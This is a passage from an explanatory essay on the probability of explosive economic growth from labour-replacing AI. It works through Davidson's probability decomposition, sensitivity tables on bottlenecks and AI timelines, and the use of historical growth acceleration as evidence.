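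The forecasts also stop in 2049, which leaves half a century for growth to change. With rapid AI progress, the AI experts' median rises from 3.7% in 2025–2029 to 5.3% in 2045–2049. In the growth equation, that corresponds to a B of about 0.4, and if that trend continued, growth would reach 30% in about 2085. The economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%, which implies a B of about 0.09 and nearly three more centuries before growth reaches 30%. These longer projections are extrapolations that nobody in the survey made. A modest forecast for the 2040s is therefore compatible with an explosion before 2100 if growth is clearly rising by then, but hardly compatible with one if growth has only moved up by a point and stayed there.

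### Splitting the probability

The chance of explosive growth depends on whether AI able to replace workers arrives in time, and on what happens to growth if it does. One equation combines them:

P = p · q + (1 − p) · z

Here P is the overall chance of explosive growth, p is the chance that the AI arrives in time, q is the chance of an explosion if it does, and z is the chance of an explosion without it.

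Davidson puts p at 45%. This is a weighted average of three estimates: 45% from a survey of AI researchers, 50% from his reading of Cotra's forecast of when enough computing power will be affordable, and 15% from his earlier study of how long comparable technologies took to develop. He gives the estimate based on Cotra's forecast 70% of the weight. He uses 2080 as the deadline in case growth takes a couple of decades to build up, although he expects it to take only years.

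For q, he gives an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Together these make 60%, though he says he would have chosen about 75% if he had estimated q directly. He puts z at 2%, to cover causes such as copying human minds onto computers or radical biotechnology. The equation then gives

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

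or about 30% after rounding. The next table changes these inputs.

| Case | p | q | z | Chance of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 45% | 60% | 2% | 28% |
| AI unlikely | 15% | 60% | 2% | 11% |
| AI very likely | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54% |
| Bottlenecks usually win | 45% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Bottlenecks seldom win | 45% | 75% | 2% | 35% |
| Other causes more likely | 45% | 60% | 10% | 33% |
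| Sceptical about AI and its effects | 15% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Confident about both | 90% | 75% | 2% | 68% |

Changing z makes little difference unless AI is unlikely to arrive, but plausible changes to p or q can change the answer by tens of percentage points.

Davidson's p now looks too low, because many forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier since he made his estimate in 2021. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for the first "general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. In a large 2023 survey, computer scientists gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every cognitive and physical task by 2047. These events differ from the one Davidson had in mind, but the forecasts would make a p of 80% by 2080 reasonable. With his other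 numbers unchanged, the chance of explosive growth would be 48%, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

Newer evidence hasn't settled q in the same way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research, contrasts this year's models by Jones and Tonetti and by Davidson and colleagues, which still differ on how much bottlenecks would limit growth.

If the probability of acceleration (p) is 80% and the probability that acceleration becomes explosive (q) is 10%, the chance of explosive growth is 8%. If q is 60%, the chance is 48%. Current evidence doesn't rule out either figure. Someone who puts a lot of weight on the 2026 survey will be near the lower one, and someone who trusts the models of full automation will be near the higher one.

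### Acceleration that stops short of an explosion

Growth could become permanently faster without ever reaching 30% a year. Few sources estimate the chance of a lasting acceleration of any size, but Davidson's categories allow a rough inference. He gives a 30% chance to an explosion and 8% to a long period of growth between 5% and 30%, for a total of 38%, or 35% without his rounding. The chance of any lasting acceleration must be somewhat higher, because a permanent rise from 2% to 4% would fall into his 1.5–5% category. The total also isn't quite the chance of super-exponential growth, since it includes a single jump to a higher steady rate.

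By his estimates, about four in five large accelerations turn into explosions. That ratio depends on his assumptions that a bottleneck has only a 25% chance of stopping an explosion and that, if a bottleneck does appear, there is an 80% chance growth will already have passed 5%. The table varies these two assumptions and keeps p at 45%.

| Chance that a bottleneck prevents an explosion | Chance that it takes effect only after growth passes 5% | Explosive growth | Growth above 5%, explosive or not |
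|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 28% | 35% |
| 75% | 80% | 10% | 32% |
| 75% | 20% | 10% | 16% |

Someone who finds the bottleneck arguments convincing can therefore think explosive growth unlikely and still give a large acceleration about a one-in-three chance. The last row is closer to the forecasts of the economists in the 2026 survey, who expected even rapid AI progress to raise growth to only 3.5%.

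Explosive growth requires acceleration, so it can't be more likely than acceleration. Someone who gives acceleration a 5% chance can give explosive growth at most 5%. But acceleration could be likely and explosive growth still unlikely. Evidence that growth will rise to 6% or 8% makes an explosion more likely, but those rates are still far below 30%, and the bottlenecks might take effect at any rate in between.

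### Why a growth forecast can't count against AI

Anyone who forecasts GWP to 2100 has to assume something about AI, even if only by leaving it out. This is a problem for some people's argument that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive this century because economists expect growth of 2–3%.

Suppose an economist accepts Davidson's q of 60% but thinks labour-replacing AI has only a 1.5% chance of arriving in time. If nothing else could cause an explosion, the economist should put the chance of explosive growth at 0.9%. That figure is low almost entirely because of the 1.5%, so citing it as evidence that AI won't arrive would count the economist's opinion about AI twice.

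The record of steady growth can't resolve this circularity, because it contains no information about when AI will replace workers. It would also be circular to treat a forecast of explosive growth that assumes advanced AI as evidence that such AI is coming.

How much this matters depends on why growth forecasts differ. O'Neill and colleagues think they differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't. They add that the low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. If they are right, much of the disagreement that seems to be about economics is about what AI will be able to do.

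Karger and colleagues reach a different conclusion from their survey of economists. They attribute about 80% of the total variation in growth forecasts for 2045–2049 to individual forecasters' own uncertainty, another 19% to disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would happen. Some of that 19% may still concern AI, since two people can both assume "rapid progress" and imagine different machines. But even economists who assumed rapid progress expected low growth by the standards of this debate, so their low overall forecasts can't be due only to doubts about AI.

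The circularity argument therefore applies only to p. An overall growth forecast is not independent evidence about whether AI will arrive, but a forecast that assumes AI has arrived is evidence about its effect on growth, however good or bad the forecaster's reasons are. If q is low, "transformative AI" in Cotra's sense is unlikely, because she defined the term by growth of 20–30% a year, but AI that can do every job may still arrive.

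### How much weight past acceleration can bear

One could instead infer that growth will probably accelerate again because it has accelerated for most of history. Davidson built a simple model to see what this would imply. He divided the past into periods in which GWP grew by 60% and recorded how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model picks one of these changes at random, applies it to the current growth rate, then repeats. It is more likely to pick recent changes, because each change gets 90% as much weight as one from when GWP was twice as large.

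On average, each doubling of GWP raised the growth rate by about 40%. Davidson's model gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, with a 15% chance that it never happens. These dates are much later than those from Roodman's model, whose median is in the 2040s, because Davidson's model starts from recent growth instead of predicting a quick return to the long-run trend. If changes from when GWP was half as large get 80% as much weight instead of 90%, the median moves to about 2129, though Davidson considers that discount unreasonably steep.

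The model's 50% chance of an explosion by 2093 assumes that the old feedback still works, because Davidson made no allowance for the demographic transition. He considers its results reasonable only if the theory behind past acceleration is correct and still applies. In that case, an explosion would be the natural expectation for this century. His own estimate for a world without advanced AI is the 2% in the split, though he thinks 5–10% could also be reasonable because the next cause may be something nobody can yet foresee.

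If the old feedback can return only with AI, past acceleration is not evidence about p. It can still raise q, by making it more plausible that growth speeds up when labour can be accumulated. Davidson's 80% chance that AI would tend to cause explosive growth rests partly on theories that explain the long-run record. If a reader distrusts the ancient data and lowers that figure to 50%, q falls from 60% to about 38%, and the overall chance of explosive growth falls from 28% to 18%.

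History also supports acceleration better than it supports a fast explosion. In Roodman's model, growth takes about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30%. If AI only restored that pattern, it would have to arrive by about 2045 to cause explosive growth by 2100. If it arrived in 2080, growth would have to make the same rise in 20 years. That would require B, which sets how strongly growth increases with output, to be 1.5, nearly three times Roodman's 0.55. For AI that arrives after the 2040s, the case for an explosion this century therefore has to rest on models in which machines quickly build more machines.
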